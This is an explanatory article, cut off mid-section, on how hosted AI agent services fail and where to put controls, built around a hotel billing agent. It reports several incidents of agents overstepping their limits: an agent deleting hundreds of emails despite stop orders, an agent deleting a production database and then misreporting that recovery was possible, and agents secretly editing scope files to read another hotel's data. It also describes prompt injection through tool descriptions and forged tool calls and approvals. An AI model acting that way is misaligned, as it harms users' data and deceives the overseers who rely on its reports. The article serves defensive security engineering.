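# Six ways an agent execution service fails, and where each must be stopped

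## What an agent execution service does with a task

An agent execution service is a hosted system that runs AI agents for many customers, from accepting a task to reporting its result. An agent is a language model that works through a task by requesting actions from other software, such as reading a file, querying a database or charging a card. The model only produces text. The service holds the customers' permissions and passwords, carries out the requested actions and records the outcome. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells one such service, called AgentCore. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers Claude Managed Agents in beta. *Claude Managed Agents overview* recommends it for tasks that run for minutes or hours.

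These services can fail in six ways. One customer's agent may reach another customer's data (cross-tenant access). A permission may keep working after the reason for it has ended (stale permission). A key or password may end up where the model or an outsider can read it (credential leakage). Text planted in an email or document may steer the model (prompt injection). The service may make the same payment twice (duplicate side effect), or report a task as done when it is not (false completion).

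### A billing run, from noon to six

Suppose a company manages several hotels for their owners. Each hotel is a separate *tenant*, a customer whose data and agents the service must keep apart from everyone else's. At noon the company's finance manager starts an agent to settle one hotel's month-end accounts. The agent must go through reservations, invoices and correspondence, charge three business customers (an airline that lodges its crews there, a building firm and a conference organiser), and email a summary to the manager. The job takes six hours, which is within current limits. AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* gives eight hours as the default maximum life of the machine behind one session.

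The service must first establish who is asking. The manager's request carries a signed token from the company's identity provider, the system that handles staff logins. The service checks the token's issuer, signature and expiry, then opens a session for this one task. AgentCore also accepts a plain user identifier in a request header, but AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* warns that the service does not verify it. The customer must also tie the session to the right person. According to AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances*, the service checks the format of a session identifier but not whether it belongs to the caller. If the hotel company's software logs in to AgentCore with one shared identity and accepts session identifiers directly from users' browsers, one employee can send a request into another's session.

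A credential's *entitlement* is the full set of tenants or resources it can reach, and a management company's entitlement is wide. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about a production system whose tenants are hotels, reports that most users there have a small scope, while portfolio operators have a materially larger one. The manager in the example can reach every hotel the company runs, although today's job concerns only one of them.

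To act on any of this, the agent needs *credentials*, which are keys, tokens or passwords that prove identity to another system and carry permissions there. A common form is the *access token*. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2024), from the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, defines it as a credential representing specific access attributes, such as scope and lifetime. It works like a hotel key card, which opens certain doors until checkout. The billing run needs one token for the hotel's accounts, one for the card processor and one for the mail server. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes keeping such tokens in a vault. A proxy, a go-between program, fetches the right token and makes the outside call, so neither the model nor the code around it handles the token.

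The agent also needs a *sandbox*, a walled-off computing environment where it can run code and edit files. AWS gives each session a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own processor, memory and file system, and destroys the machine when the session ends.

The model then reads its *context window*, a limited stretch of text that holds everything it can take into account at one moment: the task, the operator's instructions, the descriptions of the available tools and whatever the agent has fetched so far, including the airline's emails. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025), or MCP, a common standard for describing tools to a model and calling them, each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a *tool schema*, which lists the parameters the tool accepts. A July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol (2026), lets a server return only the tools that the caller's permissions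 cover.

The billing agent might have a tool called `charge_customer`, with parameters for the customer, the amount and the invoice number. Once the model has worked out what the airline owes, it emits a *tool call*, the tool's name and a value for each parameter. No money has moved yet. Baig and colleagues stress that the values are model output. The model samples them from a distribution that depends on everything in the context window, and the user does not choose them directly.

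The *harness* is the program that calls the model, reads its output and carries out the tool calls. It sends the charge to the card processor, which takes the money and returns a line of text that the harness adds to the context. Engineers use the term *side effect* for a change in an outside system, such as a payment, an email or a software deployment. An *enforcement point*, ordinary code that allows or refuses an action, can sit between the model's output and the card processor. AWS's *Security and access controls* describes policies that do this on a gateway, through which the customer can route tool calls. A policy can control which callers may invoke an action, under what conditions and with what arguments. AgentCore's harness, by contrast, validates the structure of an incoming request but does not inspect the meaning of prompts.

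Something can easily break during a six-hour task. Anthropic's harness writes to a session log stored outside the harness. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes this log as an append-only record of every model call, tool call and result. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. Suppose the harness crashes at three o'clock, after the processor has charged the building firm but before its reply has reached the log. The log then shows a request without an answer, so the restarted run would probably send the request again. Anthropic's account of recovery does not cover a crash between the charge and the log entry. A request can also be repeated when the harness hasn't crashed. When a sandbox fails, the harness reports the failure to Claude as a tool error, and Claude may retry. A payment that went through just before the connection dropped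 could look like the same kind of failure to Claude.

At six o'clock the model writes that all three customers have paid, and the email goes out. The model generated this summary too, so if the processor declined the conference organiser's card at five and the model overlooked the refusal, the summary is wrong and no step so far would catch it. Anthropic's engineers saw a related fault in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, which ended tasks early as it neared the limit of its context window. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this. A better model may therefore remove one cause of unfinished work, but the service still needs a way to check whether the money arrived.

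### The layers of the service

The billing run passes through seven layers, and a control in one of them generally cannot make up for a gap in another.

- Control plane: the part that sets up agents, accepts tasks, and starts, stops and resumes sessions.
- Identity: logins, entitlements and the store of credentials.
- Sandbox and shared infrastructure: the machines where the agent's code runs, with any disks, networks and memory stores that agents have in common.
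- Model and context: the language model and the text in its context window.
- Harness and tools: the loop around the model, the tools it can call and any gateway in front of them.
- Outside systems: the hotel's accounts, the card processor and the mail server. The service sees only their replies.
- Reporting: logs, status messages and the final account of the task.

How well agent sessions are isolated depends on configuration. AgentCore uses microVMs to keep sessions apart. A customer can instead run agents on ordinary servers in its own AWS account, where several agents may share one machine. AWS warns that any code on such a machine can read every agent's credentials. An agent that runs with elevated privileges there can also stop the components that collect its logs, so a fault in the sandbox can disrupt reporting.

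A company that buys a hosted service still has to do some of this itself. Under AWS's published division of duties, Amazon is responsible for isolating microVMs, patching operating systems and keeping the service available. The customer is responsible for matching sessions to users, setting permissions, validating input and preventing prompt injection. Judging whether AgentCore is fit for the billing run therefore means judging the hotel company's own software as well.

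### Where the six failures begin

| Failure | Layer where it begins | Rule it breaks | Does it need an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-tenant access | Control plane or identity: a session without a verified owner, or an entitlement wider than the task | Work for one tenant touches only that tenant's data | No. A mix-up is enough, though an attacker can provoke it |
| Stale permission | Identity | A permission ends when the facts that justified it change | No. An attacker may exploit it |
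| Credential leakage | Sandbox and shared infrastructure | Secrets stay out of reach of the model and the code it writes | Not for the exposure, usually for the harm |
| Prompt injection | Model and context | Only the user and the operator give the agent instructions | Yes |
| Duplicate side effect | Harness and tools | One intended action changes the outside system once | Usually not |
| False completion | Reporting | A report of success matches the state of the outside systems | Usually not |

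The last column matters for testing because a security team that looks only for intruders will tend to miss duplicate charges and false summaries, which a dropped connection or a model error can cause without any intruder.

A failure can also begin in one layer and cause damage in another, and one attack can involve several failures. *Inside the Agent Stack*, by the security vendor research group Zenity Labs, describes an attack on AgentCore in which an insider registers a malicious tool server on a gateway that finance teams share. The tool's description contains a prompt injection, an instruction to call the tool at the end of every interaction, which causes a chief financial officer's AI assistant to send the attacker a confidential revenue summary. Weeks later, after the insider has left and the company has revoked his access, the tool server still works because nobody removed it from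 the gateway. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible in a badly configured deployment, but not how often such attacks happen.

### The confused deputy

The cross-tenant and injection cases stem from a problem older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, published in *Operating Systems Review* in October 1988, Hardy told what he called a nearly true story about a compiler, a program that translates source code. The story took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

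Tymshare's customers could run the compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff had given it a licence to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system let the compiler write to that file because the compiler had the licence, and the billing information was lost.

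A *confused deputy* is a program, like this compiler, that has more authority than the person making a request and is induced to use that authority on their behalf. The compiler drew authority from both the user who ran it and its own licence, and it could not specify which it was using for a given write. Hardy found the obvious repairs inadequate. Checking for the billing file's name would leave other sensitive files unprotected, and banning writes to the whole directory would stop people with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare did add a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy proposed the *capability*, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies a file and grants access to it. Users would give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and they could not give it one for the billing file unless they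 had one themselves.

The billing agent is also a deputy. It acts with the finance manager's authority over every hotel while reading messages from outsiders who have none. Suppose an email in the airline's correspondence asks for last month's invoices from all the company's hotels. If the model complies, a check of the manager's entitlement will pass for each hotel, since the manager may read them all. The agent is arguably a worse deputy than the compiler, because the model's choice of resource is sampled and its instructions arrive mixed with its data. Baig and colleagues therefore call it a stochastic deputy.

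AWS's defence against confused deputies covers a narrower case, using conditions on a role to limit which AgentCore resources may assume it. AWS also advises that an agent's role should have no more privileges than the people who can invoke the agent. That advice would have helped at Tymshare, but it does not help with the invoices, because the excess authority there is the manager's own.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

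*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, describes two widely used principles for limiting a deputy. One is *least privilege*, which means that every program and every user should work with only the privileges the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, but it also reduces the number of programs to audit after a misuse. The billing run needs only the privileges to read one hotel's accounts, charge three customers and send one email.

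The permissions of an AgentCore agent's role apply to everything the agent does, and AWS provides no runtime setting that narrows them for a single invocation. The agent's code can request temporary credentials with tighter limits. However, any code inside the microVM can still fetch the role's original credentials, so the tighter limits apply only to code that uses the temporary credentials.

Anthropic's engineers argue that narrow scoping relies on an assumption about what a model cannot do with a limited token, and models keep improving. They prefer to put the token where the sandbox cannot reach it. There is good reason to do both, because a token kept in a vault can still be used to cause harm through the proxy if it grants too much access.

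*Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder extended this beyond normal operation to initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, and they were sceptical of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. In the billing run, the noon lookup is such a remembered result. If the hotel's owner ends the management contract at two o'clock, a charge at five goes ahead without authority unless the system checks again. A restart after a crash is a recovery, so it also needs a fresh check. The principle also requires that every route to the agent be checked. AWS says that a caller who can reach the agent directly, without going through its gateway, bypasses every policy on the gateway.

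Checking access again can mean withdrawing it during use, which Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out may severely disrupt the work. If a billing run stops after the second of three charges, for example, someone has to sort out the incomplete billing. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not as absolute rules.

Neither principle would prevent a second charge to the building firm, because the agent has permission to charge it and the check passes both times. An idempotency key helps there. It is an identifier sent with the payment so that the processor carries out the payment at most once. The card processor's own records are the place to find out whether the conference organiser has paid.

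## Why an instruction to the model cannot be the safeguard

The easiest way to deal with all six failures would be to forbid them in the *system prompt*, the text that the harness places ahead of the user's request. For the billing run, the operator might tell the model to work on one hotel only, ignore instructions found in emails, never charge a customer twice, and report success only for payments that have cleared. A capable model will follow these instructions most of the time.

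A service can't rely on instructions to the model as its safeguard, for four reasons. An attacker can write into the same text that holds the instructions. The model may lack a fact that an instruction depends on. An action can reach an outside system without involving the model. And a model that obeys most of the time still fails often at a service that handles tens of thousands of runs a day. These reasons differ in strength, and some services can avoid one or two of these problems.

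### Orders and attacks share a channel

The model receives the operator's orders and the airline's emails in one sequence of text. A conventional program separates instructions from data with access checks and fixed control flow. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) observes that an agent often has only a sentence in its prompt to do this. The operator can put markers around the emails and tell the model that everything between them is data, but the markers are only more words in the sequence, and nothing in the model's arithmetic forces it to give the text between them zero influence.

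Their preprint uses three games to measure the difference between stating a boundary and enforcing one. In the first, the model must summarise a document that ends with an injected order to print an override code. In the second, the retrieved records include another tenant's record, which contains a secret code and an order to disclose it. In the third, a tool result names a forbidden action. A run counts as a violation if the forbidden code or action name appears in the output. Each game has eight attacked tasks, each with a harmless version. Two small open models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, played all of them, giving 16 attacked runs per game for each defence. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

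| Game | No defence | Boundary stated with markers | Forbidden text removed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected order in a document | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Another tenant's secret | 3 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Forbidden tool action | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| All games | 18 of 48 (0.375) | 21 of 48 (0.438) | 0 of 48 |

When the boundary was only stated, the models broke it slightly more often than with no defence at all. Three extra violations in 48 runs are too few to show that the markers did harm, and much larger models would probably respect them better. The zeros in the last column are almost guaranteed by the test's design, because a model can hardly print a code that it has never seen. In the benchmark, the text to remove was also known in advance. A real service can identify another tenant's records if each record carries a tenant label, but a malicious sentence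 in the airline's email has no label. When Alpay and Alpay filtered for suspicious phrases, they removed only 54% of the forbidden items.

Removal also has to match the threat. The defence that removed the other tenant's secrets stopped every leak, but it left the forbidden action visible in the tool game, and the models chose that action in all 16 runs.

This reason applies only when the model reads text that outsiders can write. It applies to the billing agent, which reads customers' correspondence. Developers can train models to give the operator's words priority over other text, but this priority is a learned tendency, and an attacker can keep rewording an email until one version works.

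### The model may lack the fact it needs

Suppose the system prompt tells the model to charge customers only while the management contract is in force. If the hotel's owner ends the contract during the run, the model can make a later charge without disobeying the prompt, because its context still describes the contract as it stood at noon.

Instructing the model never to charge twice has a similar problem, because a timeout doesn't show whether the building firm's money moved. An instruction to act exactly once may change how often the model retries, but retrying will sometimes charge the firm twice and not retrying will sometimes leave it unbilled.

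The operator can help by giving the model a tool to look up such facts, but the model has to call it, and the answer may be out of date by the time of the payment. AWS therefore recommends checking tool inputs in the tool's own code, particularly for conditions that depend on outside state or on "values the model can't know".

The missing item can be the instruction itself. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, let an autonomous agent called OpenClaw work on her main inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had told it to ask permission before taking any action, but it bulk-deleted hundreds of emails. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) puts the number at more than 200 and adds that the agent had performed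 well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox.

Yue says the agent lost her instruction during context compaction, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*. During compaction, the harness replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a shorter version so that the agent can keep working within the context window. If the shorter version leaves out an instruction, the model continues without it. This would also explain why the agent worked well in the preceding weeks, since a smaller inbox would be less likely to fill the window.

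Yue's attempts to stop the agent failed too. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, describes her screenshots, which show her sending urgent chat messages while the agent runs commands to delete mail in bulk. The agent had labelled one of these commands a "Nuclear option". Yue wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer, a Mac mini.

This account of the incident comes from Yue herself. The database lists the deletion as attempted, while news reports describe it as completed. Neither version involves an attacker. The agent's access to the mailbox allowed deletion, and both the order to wait and the orders to stop were text for the model to interpret. If the harness had held every delete command until Yue approved it, the contents of the compacted conversation would not have mattered.

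### The harmful path may not pass through the model

Instructions can govern only what the model decides. At Black Hat USA in August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi of the company Stealth presented a group of flaws that let tools run without any such decision, a pattern they named CoreBreak. According to The Hacker News (2026), products from AWS, Google and Vercel ran data shaped like a tool call without checking that a model turn had produced it. In several of the attacks the model never ran, so neither the system prompt nor the model's training could have any effect.

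The flaws differ a good deal in what an attacker needed. The severity scores come from a standard scale that runs to 10.

| Product | What the attacker needed | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS: AgentCore's managed harness | A login with permission to call the harness | 8.6 | Check on AWS's servers, in place by 31 July 2026 |
| Google: Agent Development Kit (ADK) for Python | A way to alter or insert events in an agent's session history | 9.3 | Version 2.5.0, 16 July 2026 |
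| Vercel: harness packages for the coding agents Codex and OpenCode | Linux, a live session with at least one tool outside the sandbox, and untrusted code already running inside it | 6.3 for each package | Versions 1.0.29 (Codex) and 1.0.28 (OpenCode), 10 July 2026 |

A request to AgentCore's harness contains a list of messages. AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) explains that if the last message included a block formatted as a tool call, the harness could run the named tool directly. At the hotel company, an employee allowed to call the harness could have written a `charge_customer` request by hand and chosen the amount. Callers could reach only the tools configured on that harness, so an attacker gained nothing from a harness without tools. AWS now rejects such blocks before they reach the loop that runs tools, and its customers did not have to install anything.

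Google's flaw affected human approval, which many operators would regard as their strongest safeguard. ADK lets a developer mark a tool as needing confirmation, which holds each call until a person approves it. An attacker with access to the session history could forge that approval. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, ADK did not verify that the tool belonged to the agent, that the tool required confirmation, or that the approved arguments matched the original call. An attacker could therefore approve a charge the model had never requested, or change the amount in a real request. trackr.live's *CoreBreak*, an unsigned blog post, concludes that before version 2.5.0, auditors could not rely on an approval record alone to prove that the action someone approved was the one that ran.

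Google fixed a second flaw in the same release. In a mode that lets an agent resume an interrupted run, ADK accepted user messages that contained function calls and could execute those calls. The mode is off by default. The entry in the vulnerability database does not cover this flaw, so a company that relies on that entry alone would miss it.

In Vercel's packages, some tools run on the host machine outside the sandbox, and a relay passes requests to them. NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* and *CVE-2026-64651 Detail* report that the relay accepted requests from any process whose command line contained the file path of an approved helper script. Malicious code in the sandbox, perhaps from a software library that the agent had installed, could include that path in its own command line and then look up secrets, deploy software or call cloud services. The patched relay accepts a request only if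 it matches a short-lived, single-use authorization for that exact tool and input. The authorization comes from a model event that Vercel's software has observed.

Several openings remained after the patches. The researchers say AgentCore's harness is built on Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit. On 5 August, the Python version of Strands still ran a tool call in the last message without calling the model first. This shortcut has a legitimate use in resuming interrupted work. A contributor proposed removing it in April, but the project closed the proposal in June without adopting it. Ingber and Ivgi report that AWS considers this behaviour the customer's responsibility.

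Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* now documents the shortcut and advises developers to build the message history only from their own application. Developers who must accept history from a caller should strip tool calls from the end repeatedly, because removing one message can expose another tool call before it. This does not remove forged tool results, which can mislead the model about what has happened. For example, a forged result stating that the airline had paid could lead to a false completion.

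Customers can also deploy agents directly on AgentCore Runtime, the hosting layer beneath the managed harness. AWS provides no server-side protection against these blocks there, so the customer's code has to reject them. AWS also warns that a caller who can set certain fields in a harness request can switch it to a different model or provider. The operator may then be running a different model from the one they tested for following instructions.

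None of the advisories addresses whether anyone used these flaws before the fixes, and trackr.live found no public evidence that anyone did. CoreBreak therefore gives no estimate of how often this happens, but it shows that the path can exist, and the path existed in products from three companies at once. The patches restore the model's control only over the paths that someone has found and closed. The repeated charge after a harness crash is the same problem without an attacker, since the model decided on that charge only once.

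### A low failure rate still produces failures

Suppose a service handles 50,000 runs a day and its model disobeys an important instruction in 0.1% of them. That is 50 failures a day, or 1,500 in 30 days. If the 0.1% applies to each tool call instead, and a run makes 20 calls, about 2% of runs, or roughly 990 a day, contain at least one failure. This assumes that failures are independent, but in practice one misleading phrase in a common invoice format could affect many customers' runs on the same afternoon. Operators would also need thousands of trials to show that the rate is as low as 0.1%.

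How much this matters depends on the failure. Fifty clumsy summaries a day would be a nuisance, but showing one hotel's accounts to another hotel's owner fifty times a day could end the business. The argument also counts against any imperfect control, including one in ordinary code, where the CoreBreak flaws occurred.

A faulty check in code usually fails the same way under the same conditions, so engineers can reproduce the fault, correct it and deploy the correction for every customer, as AWS did on its managed service. A model that breaks an instruction once in a thousand runs is much harder to fix. Engineers can rewrite the instruction or train the model further, but then they have to measure the failure rate again, and it will rarely be zero.

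### What instructions and training can do

Instructions do change a model's behaviour. In the tool game of AgentSecBench, stating the boundary reduced the runs with a forbidden action from 15 of 16 to 11 of 16, even with very small models. Training can remove some failures altogether. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended tasks early near the limit of its context window, but Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did. An instruction in the system prompt also takes almost no effort to write, and an operator can change it in minutes.

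The best argument for instructions to the model concerns cases that nobody foresaw. Strands Agents points out that developers can't define every rule in advance, because much of what an agent does emerges only while it runs. Rules written into the agent's own code also end up scattered through the program, make audits harder, and require a new deployment for each change. The project therefore argues for run-time checks that are separate from the agent's main code, with the model handling matters of judgment. A model might detect that an invoice for a crew's rooms includes a wedding party's bar bill, which a rule limiting the amount of a charge would miss.

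Instructions also make the controls behind them more effective. According to Alpay and Alpay, the rate of harmful actions that take effect is at most the rate at which the model proposes them multiplied by the share that a later check misses. If the model proposes 50 forbidden charges a day and the check misses 1% of them, one gets through about every two days. An instruction that halves the number of proposals also halves the number that get through. But the calculation depends on the check working on the proposals it actually receives, and an attacker will look for the ones it misses.

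So there are good reasons to keep the instructions in the billing agent's prompt, but the hotel can't rely on them to protect its customers from a mistake.

### What a control needs instead

A control needs access to the fact that its decision depends on. To catch a revoked permission, it must check at the moment of the charge with the system that holds the contract. To resolve a timed-out payment, it must check the processor's record. After Vercel's repair, the relay has evidence that a model requested this tool with this input, which is enough to stop forged requests but doesn't show that the request was a good idea. If an email leads the billing model to charge the wrong customer, the model event is genuine and the relay will pass the request on.

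Sometimes only a person knows the relevant fact. OpenClaw's harness could not have found out from any database which emails Yue wanted to keep. The harness then has to hold the action, prompt her for an answer, and tie that answer to the exact tool and arguments, as Google's patch now requires.

The control must also be able to block an action before it happens. AWS describes a hook, code that runs just before a tool and can cancel the call if it detects a problem in the input. Even a complete log can't do this. Canyon Road's *When an AI Agent Complies*, a blog post by a company that sells controls of this kind, describes a case from 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was using a coding agent on Replit, an online programming platform. The agent had permission to write to the application's environment, and it deleted a live production database. It then generated synthetic data as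 a replacement and claimed that recovery was possible. A record of the deletion could only have helped with the clean-up.

A consent check offers little protection if the model can switch it off. Strands Agents has a tool that asks the operator for consent before running operating-system commands. The check was ordinary code, but the model could disable it by setting one of the tool's arguments, `non_interactive`, to true. AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* warns that text planted in a document could lead the model to do this and run arbitrary commands without approval. Version 0.8.0 fixed the flaw.

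Finally, the control has to be on every path to the action. A check that runs when the model produces a tool call would have missed the hand-written requests in CoreBreak, and it would miss a charge that recovery code resends after a crash. A gateway that callers can bypass has the same weakness. For the billing run, a natural place for the check is the proxy that holds the card processor's token, provided nothing else in the service holds a copy. Every charge then has to pass through the proxy, whether the request comes from the model, a restarted harness or an employee with a script.

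## Keeping one tenant's data from another tenant's agent

The proxy that holds the card token can block a wrong charge, but it can't control what the billing agent reads. Once another hotel's accounts enter the context window, the agent may repeat them in an email or summary. The service therefore has to separate tenants wherever their data or agents could mix, from the arguments of a tool call to the software that starts the agents.

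Data can leak between tenants without an attacker. Asana, which makes project-tracking software, released an MCP server in May 2025 so that AI tools could work with its customers' data. In June it found a bug that could show one organisation's data to server users from other organisations. The bug may have affected about 1,000 customers. Asana said the cause was a fault in its own software, not an intruder, and took the server offline for nearly two weeks.

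### A tenant argument that passes every check

When a service holds many customers' data, the caller usually names a tenant, and the server checks that the caller may see that tenant's data before returning the rows. For the billing run, the tool might be `get_reservations(hotel_id, limit)`, and the server would check whether the finance manager may see that hotel's data.

This works with ordinary software because the source code determines which `hotel_id` the program sends. An outsider would have to change the code or steal a credential to alter the request. When a language model fills in `hotel_id`, an outsider may only need to get text into the model's context window.

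Baig and colleagues describe a "stochastic deputy", which has authority over more resources than the current request needs and chooses which to use. It samples that choice, with no guarantee that it is right, and its instructions arrive mixed with its data. Testing can't rule out a wrong choice, because any number of successful trials only puts an upper limit on the failure rate.

The server's check doesn't help, because the manager may see every hotel. Write $E(p)$ for the set of tenants that user $p$ is entitled to, and $\text{Rows}(t)$ for the data of tenant $t$. One successful injection can then reach

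$$\text{Reachable}(p) = \bigcup_{t \in E(p)} \text{Rows}(t)$$

which is every row of every tenant in the entitlement. If the management company runs 20 hotels, an email that misleads the billing agent can expose the records of all 20, although the job concerns one. For an employee who works at a single hotel, the same email exposes only that hotel.

### What happened when the argument was removed

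Baig and colleagues tested this by giving agents a hotel task and varying the tool. The user was entitled to three hotels and was working in one. Some agents had a tool with a hotel argument, which the server checked against the user's entitlement. Others had `get_reservations(limit)`, for which the server took the hotel from the session. A third group had the tool with the hotel argument and a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data. A run counted as a leak if the server's log showed a tool result containing any row from a hotel other than the one the user was working in, regardless of what the agent said it had done.

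The experiment consisted of 373 trials on eight model configurations, including Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three versions of GPT-5.6. Some trials contained obvious injections, but the most revealing request was an ordinary one from a user who was preparing a comparison across properties and wanted the same figures for another hotel.

| Tool | Runs with the comparison request | Agent tried to read the other hotel | Other hotel's rows returned |
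|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel argument, checked by the server | 41 | 26 | 26 |
| No hotel argument | 56 | At least 24 | 12, all by forging the scope |
| Hotel argument plus an instruction | 33 | 0 | 0 |

With the argument present, the server fulfilled all 26 attempts. That result means little by itself, because the server was built to serve any hotel in the entitlement. The user was also allowed to see the data, and in many companies the comparison would be legitimate. The trials measured how readily models widen a task. Every model except GPT-5.6 did so in every run of this kind. Several agents pointed out the authorization problem and then supplied the figures anyway.

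After the argument was removed, agents could no longer name another hotel in a valid call. In the MCP version, the tool schema omitted the argument, and the server rejected any call that included it. But 12 of the 56 runs still returned another hotel's data. The test kept the session's scope in a plain text file, and these agents used a shell, a program for running operating-system commands, to switch the session to another hotel. Five wrote a new scope file and seven edited the existing one, all without telling the user.

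Eleven of the twelve were Gemini 3.1 Pro and one was GPT-5.4 mini. To test whether shell access explained the forgeries, the researchers ran Claude Opus 5 without the argument, 15 times with a shell and 15 times without one. It forged nothing in either condition. An agent can forge the scope only if it can write to the file, but whether it does seems to depend on the model, and an operator may change models at any time.

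Claude retrieved the other hotel's data in all 18 runs without the instruction and in none of the 18 runs with it. The other 15 runs in that row used GPT-5.6, which had declined the request without being told to. The researchers never tried the instruction on Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 mini, the two models that forged their scope, so the zero doesn't show whether the instruction would stop them. Three of the four authors work for Fandaqah, the company that runs the hotel system they studied, and nobody has repeated the comparison on another system.

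### A credential for one hotel

Even with `hotel_id` removed, the billing run's call to `get_reservations(limit)` can return rows from all 20 hotels if the server takes its scope from the manager's full login. Baig and colleagues aim to limit an agent's reads to what the user is entitled to see, but they acknowledge that this may be more than the tenant intended for a session.

The design also allows an earlier tool to list the permitted tenants and select one, with the server checking the selection. If the model makes that selection, an email can influence it again. It is safer for the hotel company to have the manager choose the hotel on an ordinary screen before the model starts. The identity provider then issues a signed token for that hotel alone, and the server takes the scope only from the token. An injected email can then reach at most one hotel's data through this tool. A manager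 who wants to compare hotels has to start a task with a token that lists them, which is inconvenient for people who do this often.

The signature blocks the method that the twelve agents used, because an agent that edits the token can't produce a valid signature without the identity provider's private key. The deployed server rejected all seven kinds of missing, expired or altered credentials that Baig and colleagues tried, but they did not test the whole path with a valid token.

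Code that reads the token can still have bugs. During development, the team found that its parser accepted digits from other scripts, so a group with a hotel number in Arabic-Indic digits in its name would have granted access to the hotel with the same number in ordinary digits. An administrator reading the list of groups would have thought the two versions of the name referred to different groups.

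### Where to apply the filter

The database typically holds all tenants' rows in the same tables, with a column identifying each row's owner. Every query needs a filter on that column. If developers have to write the filter in each tool, someone will eventually forget, and the tool will return other tenants' rows without raising an error.

The service can move the filter into the database. Baig and colleagues describe an application account that can read only *views*, which are saved queries that act like tables and already contain the filter. If a tool tries to read the underlying table, the database denies access. PostgreSQL and SQL Server have a built-in feature, *row-level security*, that serves the same purpose. The hotel system uses MySQL, which lacks this feature, so the team built views.

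A service that can't change its database can put the tenant filter in one application module and send every query through that module. The module in the hotel system adds the filter automatically and rejects queries written as plain text. The application still has full access to the database, so code that opens its own connection can read every tenant's rows.

| | Filter in the database | Filter in one module |
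|---|---|---|
| A tool author forgets the filter | The view supplies it | The module supplies it or raises an error |
| Code goes around the intended route | The database denies access | The code can read every tenant |
| Work needed in the database | Views and restricted accounts, or row-level security | None |
| Median query time, 3 tenants | 383 ms | 444 ms |
| Median query time, 10 tenants | 892 ms | 1,065 ms |
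| Median query time, 20 tenants | 1,549 ms | 10,117 ms |

The live system uses the module because changing the production database requires approval. The team has tried the complete version, which uses views, only on a local copy. The times in the database column are for queries in the form those views would use.

A badly written database filter can make a query 57 times slower. The first version of the filter received the permitted tenants as a list and used a function to check whether each row's owner was on it. Wrapping the column in a function stops the database from using its *index*, a sorted lookup structure, to jump to the right rows, so it goes through the whole index instead. With three tenants, the query took 5,781 milliseconds. The team then rewrote the filter to turn the list into a small temporary table and look up each tenant in the index, and the same query took 101 milliseconds.

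That ratio compares two ways of writing the filter. The difference between the database and the module is about 6.5-fold at 20 tenants. The repair also needs an index on the tenant column, and roughly a fifth of the tables the agents could query had none.

The module slows down suddenly somewhere between 10 and 15 tenants, where MySQL stops using the tenant index and picks another one. Baig and colleagues attribute this to the lack of an index covering both the tenant and the deletion date, but they could not confirm it because they were working on a read-only copy. A token for one hotel would avoid the sudden slowdown, but the module still took 1.4 seconds for a single tenant, compared with 0.2 seconds for the database version.

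A query that combines several tables has to filter every one of them by tenant. If a guest stays at one hotel and later books at another in the same system, the second hotel's booking may point to a guest record that the first hotel created. In the hotel system's most affected pair of tables, 15.72% of rows crossed between tenants in this way, and every crossing record the team inspected contained a name and a telephone number. A query that filters only the bookings would disclose those details.

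Reusing database connections can also leak data. Applications often keep connections open to save time, but in MySQL a reused connection keeps the tenant scope from the previous request unless the application resets it. A correct query can then return the wrong tenant's rows, with nothing unusual in the audit trail. Baig and colleagues avoid this by opening a new connection for every request, which takes 638 milliseconds, about 21 times as long as a typical query. They measured this over a private network link, so a service closer to its database would lose less time. They now think resetting the scope on each reuse is worth reconsidering, though a mistake in the reset would cause the same leak.

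Strict filters can also hide data that the agent needs. In one large table, more than three quarters of the rows had no tenant recorded, and both kinds of filter left them out. This leaks no data, but a billing run that misses some of a hotel's transactions may send invoices that are too low.

Agents that search documents by meaning need the same protection. A *vector index* stores each passage as a list of numbers and returns the passages closest to the query. If all hotels share one index, a search for the airline's room rates may return another hotel's contract. Each passage therefore needs a tenant label, and the index should filter by that label before ranking the results. If it filters after ranking, another hotel's passages may take all the top places, leaving no results once they are removed. The service can also give each tenant a separate index, but it must then maintain many small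 ones. Relying on the model to ignore other tenants' passages is risky, as the leaked secrets in AgentSecBench showed.

### Separate sandboxes with a shared service

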